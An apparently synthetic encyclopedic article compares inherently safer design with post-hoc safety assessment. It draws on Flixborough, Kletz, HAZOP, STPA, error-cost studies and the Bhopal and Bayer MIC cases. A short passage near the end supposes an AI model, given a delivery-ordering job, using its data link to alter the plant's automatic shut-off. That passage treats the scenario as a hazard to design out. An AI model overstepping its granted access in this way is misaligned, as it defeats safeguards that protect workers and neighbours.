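# Inherently safe design and post-hoc safety assessment of engineered systems

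## Making a system safe and showing that it is safe

There are two ways to support a claim that a chemical plant, an aircraft or a railway signal is safe. Engineers can remove danger from the system while designing it, for example by using less of a toxic liquid or running a process at a lower temperature. They call this inherently safer design. Or they can try to show, through tests, calculations and argument, that a finished design is safe enough. This is post-hoc assessment, and it comes so late that its findings can hardly change the design. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can likewise change how they train a model or examine the model once they have trained it.

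Large projects usually need both inherently safe design and safety assessment, and a good result from one cannot replace the other. A design change alters what can go wrong, while an assessment alters what people know or believe about what can go wrong, and those beliefs can be wrong.

### Hazards, safeguards and an invented plant

A hazard is a state or property of a system that can cause harm. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety specialist writing in CEP (2012), a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gave the example of chlorine, which is toxic to breathe. He concluded that because a hazard belongs to the material or the process conditions, people can reduce it only by changing the material, the quantity or the conditions.

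Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A plant can contain a very large hazard and still pose a low risk if enough safeguards protect the people it could hurt. Engineers add safeguards to control a hazard that remains. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) gives examples of passive, active and procedural safeguards. A dike around a storage tank is passive because its shape alone holds a spill. A sprinkler is active because something has to set it off. An operator trained to watch the level in a vessel and shut off the feed is a procedural safeguard.

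An invented plant, which serves purely as an illustration, shows how these terms fit together. It stores 40 tonnes of a toxic liquid in a tank that feeds a reactor. An alarm sounds if the tank is too full. If the level goes on rising, an automatic shut-off closes the filling line. Vapour that escapes through the tank's vent passes through a scrubber, a device that cleans escaping gas. The hazard is the 40 tonnes of toxic liquid. The alarm, the shut-off and the scrubber are safeguards, and if all three work perfectly for thirty years the tank will still hold 40 tonnes. Inherently safer design starts with the tank. Does the plant need that much of the liquid, or that liquid at all? (The usual strategies are to substitute, minimise, moderate and simplify.)

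Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, classified safety work by its role. Work they called "ensurance" directly improves the safety of a system, such as by adding a second, different means of performing a safety function to the design. Assessment improves knowledge about safety. Their standard example is quantitative risk assessment, which calculates the frequency and consequences of accidents from a model of how the system can fail. Assurance demonstrates safety, often to people who took no part in the other work.

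At the invented plant, replacing the tank with a smaller one and fitting the scrubber are both ensurance, so ensurance covers more than inherently safer design. Calculating how often the tank will overflow is assessment. Writing a safety case for the regulator is assurance. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for its stated use and setting, and submitting it does not change how dangerous the plant is.

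Assessment and assurance can still make a plant safer, but only if somebody acts on the findings. Rae and Alexander gave the example of engineers who, while trying to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements, discover an ambiguous requirement or a bug in the design. The same work can fill several roles at once, and determining whether a system is safe is hard to distinguish from demonstrating that it is. Regulators typically assume that work which demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger, and much depends on this assumption, which is sometimes false.

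### The Flixborough explosion

The case for working on the hazard itself owes much to the explosion at the Nypro (UK) chemical works at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe in England. The explosion wrecked the works at about 4.53 pm on Saturday 1 June 1974. It killed 28 people on the site, injured 36 others there, and damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. The official account is the court of inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975).

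Nypro made caprolactam, the raw material for nylon 6. One section of the plant used air to oxidise cyclohexane, a liquid comparable with petrol, at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm², more than eight times atmospheric pressure. The liquid flowed by gravity through six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before. On 27 March 1974 staff found reactor 5 leaking, and the next morning the plant manager saw that the crack was about six feet long. Managers decided to remove the reactor, connect reactors 4 and 6 with a pipe, and start up again with five reactors.

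They treated this as a routine plumbing job. The openings were 28 inches across, and the largest pipe on site that might work was 20 inches. The two ends were at different heights, so the pipe needed a dog-leg. Each end connected to a bellows, a flexible section that lets pipework expand. Staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that it would withstand the pressure if it were straight, but nobody did the calculation for a bent pipe. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The works engineer post was vacant, and no mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to step in.

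They missed the turning moment that the pressure exerted on the pipe. The pressure P, acting over the cross-section A of each bellows, gave a thrust PA of about 38 tonnes. The two thrusts were out of line by a distance 2e, so they produced a moment of 2PAe. The centres of the bellows lay 2L apart, so balancing this moment required a sideways force at each bellows of F = PAe/L, or about 2.8 tonnes. In normal service, bellows should carry no sideways force.

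Nypro tested the new pipe for leaks at 9 kg/cm², but the plant's safety valves opened only at 11 kg/cm². A strength test to the British Standard would have gone above 11 kg/cm², and the court thought it would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

The pipe held for two months. On 1 June, during a restart after a repair elsewhere, temperature and pressure rose higher than at any time since the pipe was installed, though no higher than careful operators might allow, and it gave way. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* puts the release at 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane, while Edwards (2014), in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, puts it at 40 tons. The liquid was about 75°C above its ordinary boiling point, so it turned to vapour as it escaped. The cloud ignited and exploded with a force that the court estimated at 15 to 45 tons of TNT.

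Eighteen of the 28 dead were in the control room, which stood very close to the reactors. Its location followed accepted practice. Nobody had designed the building to withstand an explosion, though Nypro had installed shatter-proof windows on the advice of the factory inspectors. The court said that a stronger or more distant control room might have saved lives, but that people who survived the blast behind reinforced walls might then have died in the fires. It also found that no one involved in the design or construction had imagined a major disaster happening in an instant.

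### What Kletz concluded

The court blamed the bypass, a modification that it said had spoiled a "well designed and constructed plant". It found nothing to suggest that the plant as first built had posed an unacceptable risk. It therefore mainly recommended that engineers design and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant, and that companies take special care over decisions made while a key post is vacant.

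Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), asked why so much hot cyclohexane was there to escape. He answered in a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He gave it in 1977, as the Jubilee Lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry at Widnes, and the journal *Chemistry and Industry* printed it on 6 May 1978, so writers date it to either year. In the lecture he spoke of "intrinsically safer" plants. "Intrinsically" later became "inherently" because "intrinsically safe" already had a meaning for electrical equipment.

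Kletz's answer begins with the low conversion rate. Only about 6% of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass through the reactors, so for every tonne that reacted, nearly 16 tonnes came out unchanged and had to be recycled. In a later conference paper, *Inherently Safer Plants*, he described the recycled material as getting a series of "free rides" and called such processes inefficient as well as hazardous. A process that converted more on each pass could make the same amount of product with a smaller stock of hot liquid, so a broken pipe would release less, whatever caused the break.

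Safeguards can make a worst-case accident less likely. The National Research Council committee pointed out that a smaller inventory can also limit how severe it is, since the worst possible release is the whole inventory in the worst weather. At the invented plant, a second automatic shut-off would make an overflow rarer, but up to 40 tonnes could still escape. With a 4-tonne tank, at most 4 tonnes could escape, even if every safeguard failed.

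Kletz thought that good design and operation could keep large inventories under control where they were essential. He asked only that "in designing new plants, we make a low inventory one of our aims", and complained that designers had usually given the quantity no conscious thought. He also distinguished passive safeguards from inherent safety. Using a material that does not burn avoids the weaknesses of fire insulation, which works without anyone switching it on but can fall off, or be removed for maintenance and not put back.

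Kletz and the court of inquiry may have disagreed less than Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety* suggests. The article says that the idea of keeping less material on site did not occur to the inquiry. But the court had ruled general questions of plant design and layout outside its task, and it still remarked that money spent on making the original plant safer might often bring a better return than elaborate safety systems. Half a century later, Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, accepted the bypass as the principal cause, but added that the consequences would have been much less severe with less cyclohexane, a lower temperature or a more distant control room.

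The court's remedies make another bad bypass less likely, but they do not reduce the amount that would escape if a pipe failed for another reason. The court itself observed that every part of a plant has some probability, however remote, of failing. Given that, Kletz is more convincing than the court on what designers should learn, even if the court was right about what broke.

### Safer with respect to which hazard

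The US Department of Homeland Security wanted a technical definition of inherently safer technology, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety provided one in *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010). Under this definition, a technology can be inherently safer only in comparison with another technology, and whoever makes the claim must state the hazards, their location and the population they might affect.

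This is because a change that reduces one hazard often increases another. Murphy and Ackroyd gave the example of a solvent with a lower boiling point, which can make a process inherently safer with respect to runaway reactions by acting as a thermal barrier, but not with respect to fire, because it gives off more vapour and ignites more easily. Other changes move the danger to different people. Edwards noted that bleach may be safer to transport than liquefied chlorine under pressure, but that the switch may put more trucks on the road. Similarly, the invented plant would need smaller and more frequent deliveries with a 4-tonne tank, which would be safer for the neighbours but possibly more dangerous for the driver who connects the hose.

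Some hazards cannot be eliminated because they come from the same property that makes the product useful. Hendershot's example in *Chemical Engineering Progress* was gasoline, which people want because it burns. A refinery designer can still reduce the amount of gasoline in the process at any one time. A reviewer cannot check a claim that a system is "inherently safer" unless the claim specifies the hazard.

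### When the work is done, and what for

In *Is there a simpler solution?*, an item in an ICI safety newsletter of November 1978, Kletz wrote that his company usually designed a plant, identified the hazards and then added protective equipment to control them. Designers did not generally ask whether they could remove a hazard by changing the process. By the time they carried out an operability study, a systematic search for things that could go wrong, it was often too late to ask. This is hard to reconcile with SCI's *Safety first* (2016), which reports that ICI made inherently safer design a procedure for every project in the 1970s. The newsletter is better evidence of what designers were doing in 1978 because it was written at the time and from inside the company.

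One of his examples shows how a project loses the chance. If a series of vessels runs at falling pressure, the designer can make every vessel strong enough for the highest pressure in the line, and the plant then needs no relief valves between them. But companies order vessels early in a project. Even if a later review is competent and correctly finds that stronger vessels would have been better, the order has already gone in, so the project can only add relief valves and a flare system to burn off what they release.

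Companies can also make an existing plant inherently safer. After the 1984 leak of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, many companies reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates at operating plants within a year, according to Chemical Processing. But as a project proceeds, each commitment, such as building equipment or promising a customer a particular product, makes changes harder or more expensive.

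Timing and purpose therefore separate the two approaches better than technique does. Rae and Alexander distinguish a technique from an activity, which is one use of the technique by particular people at a particular time. In fault tree analysis, for example, analysts draw a diagram that starts from an accident and traces back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For the invented plant, the accident might be toxic vapour reaching the nearby houses. On one branch, somebody overfills the tank, the operator misses the alarm, the shut-off sticks and the scrubber fails. On another, the tank wall cracks, and the alarm and shut-off do nothing because the tank is not overfull.

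Suppose an engineer draws this tree while the tank exists only on a flow diagram. The crack branch has almost no safeguards on it, and it is so serious because the tank holds 40 tonnes. The engineer can ask the chemists whether the reactor could run from a smaller tank. Now suppose a consultant draws the same tree two years after start-up, for a regulator who wants to know whether the risk is acceptable. The consultant assigns a frequency to each failure and calculates a total. If the total is too high, the owner is unlikely to rebuild the process, but can add another safeguard, have the alarm tested more often, or ask the consultant to reconsider the frequencies.

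## Finding hazards while the design can still change

A team can most easily question the size of a tank while it is still a box on a diagram. Teams use these diagrams for hazard studies, so the amount of detail in them limits which studies a team can do. In *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, Ellis proposed a sequence of three studies. Ellis, a consultant at ABB, also wrote the UK Energy Institute's 2014 guidance on inherent safety.

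At the concept stage, a project has only a block diagram, with boxes for steps such as storage or heating and basic figures for pressure, temperature and composition. Ellis recommends holding an inherent safety workshop at this point. The team imagines a dangerous event at each box and looks for ways to eliminate the hazard or make it less severe. In one of his examples, a mixture of air and vapour could explode under the roof of a storage tank, so the team suggests a roof that floats on the liquid and leaves no vapour space in normal operation. Ellis advises teams not to discuss added safeguards until the next study, to encourage creative thinking.

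The next study is hazard identification (HAZID), in which the team searches draft flow diagrams for possible major accidents. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) follows once engineers have drawn the detailed piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show individual valves and sensors. Both studies are standard practice, but Ellis complained that structured reviews of inherent safety had never been as widely accepted.

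At the invented plant, the workshop would start from a box marked "storage, 40 tonnes", and somebody would have to explain why the plant needs that much. Perhaps the supplier charges less for large deliveries. The team could weigh that saving against the danger to the neighbours. By the time of the HAZOP, the design shows a particular tank with its pipes and sensors, and nobody is discussing how much the plant needs to store.

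### A HAZOP on the feed line

HAZOP grew out of work at ICI in 1963, when a team of three spent three days a week for four months going through the plans for a phenol plant. They began with a technique for finding alternatives to the design, but later changed it to look for deviations from the design.

A modern team has at least about five members, including a designer, an operator and a leader from outside the design team. They divide the drawings into sections called nodes and state what each node should do (its design intent). Then they combine a short list of guide words with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature, so that "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow". For each deviation that makes sense, the team works out its possible causes and consequences, checks whether the existing safeguards are enough, and records an action if they are not.

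Take the pipe and pump that carry the toxic liquid from the invented tank to the reactor. The design intent is to deliver 200 kg an hour. A HAZOP team might record the following:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow | Pump stops | Other ingredients build up in the reactor | Add a low-flow alarm |
| More | Too much flow | Control valve sticks open | Reactor overheats | Add a trip that stops the pump |
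| Less | Too little flow | Pipe leaks | Toxic liquid escapes | Add gas detectors and a remote shut-off valve |
| Reverse | Flow back to the tank | Pump stops while the reactor is at higher pressure than the tank | Reactor contents mix with up to 40 tonnes of toxic liquid | Add a non-return valve |
| As well as | Water in the liquid | Delivery hose is wet | Pipe corrodes | Test each delivery |
| Part of | Liquid lacks its stabiliser | Supplier makes a mistake | Liquid reacts in the pipe | Require a certificate |
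| Other than | Wrong liquid | Driver connects to the wrong tank | Unplanned reaction | Fit a hose coupling unique to this liquid |

Entries like reverse flow justify the tedium. Every arrow on the flow diagram points from the tank to the reactor, and a designer who has looked at those arrows for a year may never consider that the liquid could flow the other way.

The table is limited by what the team knows. In 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and a vapour cloud covered 19 people, who narrowly escaped before it ignited. Ellis recounts that the company knew about this type of corrosion and the need for better steel, but that the hazard analysis team had not recognised the danger.

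### Why the answer is usually another device

Every action in the table adds a device or a rule, and none makes the tank smaller. This is partly because the method looks for deviations from the design intent, and the design intent is to hold 40 tonnes in the tank. "More level" prompts the team to discuss what happens above 40 tonnes, but not why the tank holds so much in the first place. That question, which Kletz asked, is part of the search for alternatives that ICI's team gave up when it turned to deviations.

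Timing adds to the problem because a medium-sized plant can need about 40 HAZOP meetings, and a team in its thirtieth, with the vessels on order, has little reason to reopen the choice of process. Ellis adds that engineering codes concentrate on making safeguards fit for purpose, and that design contractors usually pay little attention to a plant's running costs. A contractor therefore gains little by removing the need for an alarm that someone else would have to test for thirty years.

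A HAZOP can still lead to an inherently safer change, usually a small one. Ellis gives the example of a positive displacement pump, which keeps pushing against a closed valve and can burst the pipe. The usual remedy is a relief valve or an automatic trip, but the team could instead choose a type of pump that cannot exceed the pressure the pipe can withstand. For the earlier HAZID stage, he describes a pipe that could become cold and brittle when the pressure of the oil in it drops sharply. A team could add a temperature sensor and a trip, or specify steel that tolerates the cold.

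Ellis argues that such choices often save money over the life of a plant because nobody has to maintain the safeguards they replace. This is plausible for pumps and pipes, though he relies on worked examples rather than project accounts. He concedes that thicker walls may not save money on a large storage vessel.

### STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

The Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as it landed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that unfolding the legs in flight produced false touchdown signals. Engineers expected such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines all met their specifications, so an analyst looking for broken parts would have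 found none.

Leveson and Thomas designed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to anticipate accidents of this kind as well as ordinary failures. They treat safety as a control problem in which people and machines give commands, receive feedback and act on their estimate of the system's state. The analysis has four steps, which can be illustrated with the filling of the invented tank.

The analysis starts by listing the losses that the people affected will not accept, then the hazards that could lead to them. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* does this for a reactor fed with a toxic catalyst. It lists deaths from exposure and economic loss as the losses, and a toxic release and an inability to make the product as the hazards. The invented plant could use the same list.

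Leveson and Thomas define "hazard" more narrowly than is usual in this subject, as a state that designers want to prevent, excluding states the system must normally be in to do its job. An aircraft in flight is therefore not a hazard, and an analyst could exclude a full tank for the same reason. STPA can start before detailed drawings exist, but the analyst still has to add Kletz's question to the analysis.

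In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram that shows which people and devices can give commands, what they control, and what feedback they receive, but leaves out the pipes. At the invented plant, an operator starts the delivery and can stop it. The automatic shut-off receives a level reading from a sensor in the tank and can close the filling valve.

The third step is to examine each command for ways in which it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four types, and for the command "close the filling valve" they might produce these entries:

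- The shut-off does not close the valve when the tank is nearly full and liquid is still arriving.
- It closes the valve while the truck's pump is running, and the pressure bursts the hose.
- It closes the valve too late, after liquid has reached the vent.
- It stops holding the valve closed too soon, while the tank is still full.

Analysts keep an entry on the list even if another safeguard would probably prevent the accident, because STPA assumes the worst case.

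The fourth step is to write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. Suppose the software calculates the level from the pressure that a sensor measures at the bottom of the tank. The pressure is p = ρgh, where ρ is the liquid's density, g is gravity and h is the true level. The software divides p by ρ₀g, where ρ₀ is the usual density, so it displays a level of hρ/ρ₀. The purchasing department then switches to a supplier whose liquid is 10% less dense. The shut-off acts when the display reaches 90%, but the true level is then 90/0.9, or 100%. The tank is full even though the sensor measured the pressure correctly, the software did the calculation it was written to do, and the valve closed on command.

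A good HAZOP team might reach the same scenario through the guide words "part of" or "other than", so the two methods overlap. HAZOP leads more directly to physical surprises such as reverse flow, which can happen without any command. STPA suits accidents that arise from software, instructions and people who understand the same situation differently. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually capture how close components are to each other or how fire spreads. The piping diagrams used in a HAZOP do not show distances to scale either, so a team could complete both studies and never notice that a control room was as close to the reactors as the one at Flixborough.

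In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson reports that analysts used STPA to look for ways a new US missile defence system could launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component was working as intended. Leveson also describes a comparison on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA found causes that a fault tree analysis had missed.

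Leveson and Thomas go further, claiming that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that HAZOP and other older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They developed the method and cite presentations at their own workshops, so this claim needs independent tests. The missile defence result is harder to dismiss, since a customer would be unlikely to accept an expensive six-month delay over trivial findings. Even so, the results depend heavily on the analyst. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, introduced a more formal procedure for the fourth step, partly because beginners got stuck there and reviewers needed a way to find gaps.

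### How much more does a late change cost?

Engineers often say that early decisions determine most of a system's safety and that late changes cost far more than early ones. There is more evidence for the second claim. The first is hard to test, and the 80% figure that people quote for it usually refers to the share of manufacturing cost that design determines, which does not measure safety.

The best-known figures come from a NASA study, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), which estimated the cost of correcting a requirements error in projects such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. If the correction costs 1 unit while the team is still writing the requirements, it costs 3–8 units during design, 7–16 during manufacture, 21–78 during testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation.

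The last range is so wide because the team used three methods of estimation, one of them built on a hypothetical project. iSYSTEM's *How much do embedded systems development errors actually cost?* reproduces the results by method:

| When the team finds the error | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 8 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Build | 16 | 13–16 | 7 |
| Test | 21 | 61–78 | 28 |
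| Operations | 29 | 157–186 | 1,615 |

iSYSTEM, a vendor, concludes that the familiar steep curves rest on sound analysis. The table supports a steep rise for this type of project, but not any particular number for errors found in operation, where the highest estimate is more than 50 times the lowest.

For software, by contrast, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found little evidence that errors take longer to resolve when they are found later. It examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time by the minute. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to resolve at the first review, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing, but times varied so much between errors that these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for errors made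 in planning, which took 8 minutes to resolve at the requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

Menzies and colleagues also checked the NASA paper's table of earlier studies and judged that only one of its nine entries rested on real project data and that several were fictitious examples. They accepted that NASA's own five projects supplied real data. They also cited figures from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late in one.

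The study by Menzies and colleagues has limits that matter for safety. The typical project had six people and lasted about two months, many of the products were banking systems or web portals, and every team used the same development method, which was designed to catch problems early. The data end at delivery, so they can't be used to test NASA's largest figures. Menzies and colleagues thought the effect might still occur in very large or complex systems, and their numbers are also consistent with a moderate increase. Using older NASA software data, Page found that the effort to correct an average error often roughly doubled from one phase to the next.

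The difference probably comes from the commitments that accumulate during a project. Shrinking the hypothetical tank after start-up would require a new tank, a shutdown and a new delivery contract, while a team that releases software every day has far less to undo. None of these studies measured accidents, so they support early hazard analysis only indirectly, by showing when a project can most easily act on its findings.

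### Hazard analysis of AI systems

Adding a filter to a finished AI model can be quick, but retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Developers who find a hazard late therefore tend to add a filter, much as engineers tend to add alarms after a late hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers have neglected what safety engineers learned from past disasters. (AUC measures how well a model separates one class of cases from another.) Their main complaint is that tests for accuracy, bias or alignment examine only the model, while harm comes from how the model, its users and the organisation around it interact. They add that AI research pays too little attention to designing systems without points of hazard.

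One of their cases fits STPA well. A health care model in the United States selected patients for extra help, using the past cost of their care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. A model could predict costs perfectly and still cause the same harm, just as the sensor in the hypothetical tank measured pressure perfectly.

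*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) had already applied Leveson's ideas to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, using a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In Leveson's framework, a controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of what it controls. Dobbe found that the authorities had acted on illegitimate inputs, had no model of how a false accusation affects a family, and had set no limits to prevent that harm. He suggests that an analysis that included those effects would have led to proper routes of appeal.

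Both works make a good case that testing the model alone is too narrow. They are weaker evidence that hazard analysis would have caught the problems in time, because they were written after the outcomes were known. The missile defence analysts found hazards before their system was in use, but neither work reports a HAZOP or an STPA that a team carried out on an AI system before anyone used it.

Such a test would also face a difficulty that does not arise with a chemical plant, because AI developers do not specify everything a model will be able to do. They choose the training data and the objective, then discover some of the model's capabilities by testing it after training, and users may discover others later. A HAZOP team, however, needs a design intent for every part, and an STPA analyst needs a list of commands.

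Suppose the invented plant gives an AI model the job of ordering deliveries. Before training, an analyst can draw the command "order a delivery" as an arrow on the diagram and list the ways it could be unsafe, such as ordering when the tank has no room. The model also needs to read the stock level from the plant's computers. If it later proves skilled at finding flaws in software, it may be able to use that same connection to change the settings of the automatic shut-off. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts never to assume that a component will obey the commands it receives. That warning helps analysts examine the arrows already on the diagram, but it doesn't help them if nobody knew to draw an arrow from the model to the shut-off.

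The analyst can redraw the diagram after testing the model, and Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise their work as they learn more. By then, though, the developer has paid for the training, and the study has become partly a post-hoc assessment. Before training, the analyst can look for measures that will work whatever the model can do. At the invented plant, engineers could send the stock figures over a one-way link that carries nothing back to the shut-off, or they could install the 4-tonne tank.

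## Removing or shrinking a hazard in a physical system

Replacing the hypothetical plant's 40-tonne tank with a 4-tonne one is an example of minimising, one of the four usual strategies for making a design inherently safer.

Minimising means keeping less of a dangerous material, or using smaller equipment for hot or high-pressure work, so that less can escape. In 1985 a DuPont plant at La Porte, Texas, began making methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical used to produce pesticides. The plant made MIC as a gas and turned it into pesticide almost at once. According to the National Research Council, it stored no MIC and had only a few pounds in the process at any time, while a West Virginia plant that made MIC as a liquid stored up to 200,000 pounds.

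Substitution means using a less dangerous material or reaction. The West Virginia plant made MIC from phosgene, a gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. From 1971 to 2002, Bayer made MIC at Dormagen in Germany from diphenyl carbonate and dimethylurea, and needed neither phosgene nor chlorine. Workers at Dormagen still had to handle MIC, and the reaction produced large amounts of phenol, which is also hazardous.

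Moderation means keeping a hazardous material but holding it in a less dangerous form or condition. CEP (2023) gives the example of dynamite, which Alfred Nobel made in 1867 by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert solid to make it safer to handle. Cooling can also moderate a hazard. Methyl isocyanate (MIC) boils at 39°C, so plants store it between −10°C and 0°C, where it gives off little vapour. Engineers usually count refrigeration as moderation, but it has the weaknesses of an active safeguard because the unit can break down or people can turn it off.

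Simplifying a system means removing complications that lead people into mistakes. Staff at one plant found that important relief valves had been installed backwards after maintenance because their two ends were identical. They changed the flanges so that each valve would fit only one way round. In another of CEP's examples, an operator has to climb a staircase three times during start-up to work valves in the right order. Moving the valves cuts this to one climb. Changes like these make errors less likely, but they usually don't make the worst possible accident less severe.

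### Making the liquid as the reactor uses it

Suppose the invented plant stops buying its toxic liquid and makes it on site at the rate the reactor consumes it, 200 kg an hour. The stock falls from 40 tonnes to about 1 tonne, all of it in pipes and small vessels.

If M is the stock of hazardous material and p is the chance that all of it escapes in a given year, the average release is pM a year. With 40 tonnes and a chance of 1 in 100,000, that is 0.4 kg. If the stock is cut to 1 tonne, the chance would have to rise to 1 in 2,500 to give the same average. The cut also reduces the worst case to 1 tonne, whatever p is. This matters because p is an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas anyone can check M by measuring the vessels.

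This change would also create new risks. Forty tonnes will feed the reactor for 200 hours, or about eight days, but 1 tonne lasts five hours. If the new unit broke down for longer than that, the reactor would have to shut down and later restart, which is when accidents are most likely. The ingredients of the toxic liquid would also add their own hazards.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made methyl isocyanate (MIC) at Bhopal only as an intermediate in producing pesticide. The plant was not making MIC in December 1984, but it still held a large stock.

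On the night of 2 December, water got into a storage tank. MIC gives off heat when it reacts with water, and as the MIC warmed, it began to react with itself, which heated it further. At about 11 pm an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure. Shortly after midnight a safety valve opened, and more than 40 tons escaped. The vapour is heavier than air, so it stayed near the ground, and many people ran out of their homes into it. The National Research Council put the immediate deaths at close to 3,800. Estimates of how many people later suffered serious illness, disability or early death range from 100,000 to 200,000.

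The plant had safeguards against this kind of release, but the refrigeration equipment that should have kept the tank cold was in another part of the plant. The scrubber was not running, though it may have neutralised some of the vapour, since the liquid in it was warm the next morning. The flare tower, which should have burned off the rest, was out of service because of a corroded pipe. The water curtain was too small for a release on this scale.

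If three safeguards fail independently, each once in 10,000 times, all three will fail together once in a trillion times. At Bhopal the safeguards did not fail independently, because the same poor management had let all of them decline.

### The Bayer plant in West Virginia

Union Carbide had a plant of similar design at Institute, West Virginia, which later belonged to Rhône-Poulenc and then to Bayer. The plant kept a stock of MIC because the MIC unit ran best continuously, while the pesticide units used MIC unevenly. The unit for carbaryl, one of the main pesticides, needed MIC for only four or five months of the year. During those months, it shut down for three days after every twelve days of operation so that workers could clear out solids.

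The maximum stock of MIC fell from a peak of 1 million pounds to about 200,000 pounds, but yearly production also fell, from more than 40 million pounds in the late 1970s to around 10 million in 2008. The stock therefore went from about nine days' production to about seven, which suggests that it fell mainly because the business had shrunk, rather than because people had learned to work with less MIC.

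In August 2008, a unit making another pesticide, methomyl, exploded during start-up and killed two employees. Each night, operators pumped the next day's MIC into an above-ground tank near the unit. Debris hit the shield around the tank but did not damage the tank. The US Chemical Safety Board found that debris could have struck a vent pipe and released MIC, according to the National Research Council.

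A year later, Bayer announced a $25 million project to cut the maximum stock by 80%, to 40,000 pounds, and to stop storing MIC above ground. This was a much deeper cut than the earlier one, leaving about a day and a half's supply at the 2008 rate of production. The new maximum, about 18 tonnes, was almost half of what escaped at Bhopal. The National Research Council committee found no analysis showing why Bayer chose 40,000 pounds rather than 30,000 or 60,000. Such an analysis would have had to weigh a smaller worst-case release against more frequent start-ups, and the 2008 explosion occurred during a start-up.

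Bayer never restarted MIC production. In February 2011 local residents sued to stop it, and the court appointed Sam Mannan, a chemical engineer at Texas A&M University, to review the process. Mannan looked at two scenarios, a small leak and deliberate sabotage, and concluded that the risk was very low. Four days after this assessment, Bayer announced that it was giving up MIC because the delays would make it miss the growing season, so the lawsuit no longer had a purpose. Mannan and the residents may have agreed on the facts. The National Research Council observed that community groups often care most about how bad the worst accident could be, while plant staff point to its low estimated probability.

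### How the owners compared the alternatives

The Chemical Safety Board asked the National Research Council to examine the alternatives that Bayer and the earlier owners had considered. The companies had identified 29 ways of making MIC and studied four of them more closely. Their records ranged from detailed typed analyses to undated handwritten notes. The main entries in Bayer's comparison were as follows:

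| Process | Recycling within the process | Running cost | Waste | Complexity | New equipment, research and registration needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide (existing) | High | Low | Medium | Very high | No |
| DuPont | High | Low | Medium | High | Yes |
| Cyanate | High | High | High | Medium | Yes |
| Bayer (Germany) | Low | High | Low | Low | Yes |
| Enichem | Very high | High | Medium | High | Yes |

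Methyl isocyanate (MIC) from a new process would contain different impurities, so the US Environmental Protection Agency would have to register (approve) the pesticide again. Farmers might switch to another product while they waited.

Bayer's German process did best on recycling, waste and complexity, which are all signs of an inherently safer process. But the questions in the last column were crucial to Bayer's decision, and every alternative was bound to do badly on them because they measure the trouble of changing. The National Research Council committee also noticed that the comparison left out how much MIC each process would need to store and how likely a release into the neighbourhood would be. This was a serious omission, because those were the main reasons for considering a change.

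Bayer had technical reasons for keeping the existing process. It needed very pure MIC to make aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide that it sold as coated granules. Impurities could make the granules clump or shed dust that farmers might breathe. DuPont's process produced impure MIC at start-up, and purifying it would have meant storing some. DuPont's plant operated without a stock of MIC, but it made other pesticides, so Bayer might not have been able to copy it. The German process needed dimethylurea, which was not readily available in the United States, and it is unclear whether anyone had considered making it at Institute.

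Between 1989 and 1991, Rhône-Poulenc considered splitting up production by giving each pesticide unit its own small MIC generator. Each generator would have held less MIC, but there would have been four times as many places where an accident could happen, and the company dropped the idea.

The committee concluded that the owners had reduced some risks but had never systematically and completely assessed inherently safer options. Most of their decisions were to add safeguards to the existing process.

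### Hazard indices

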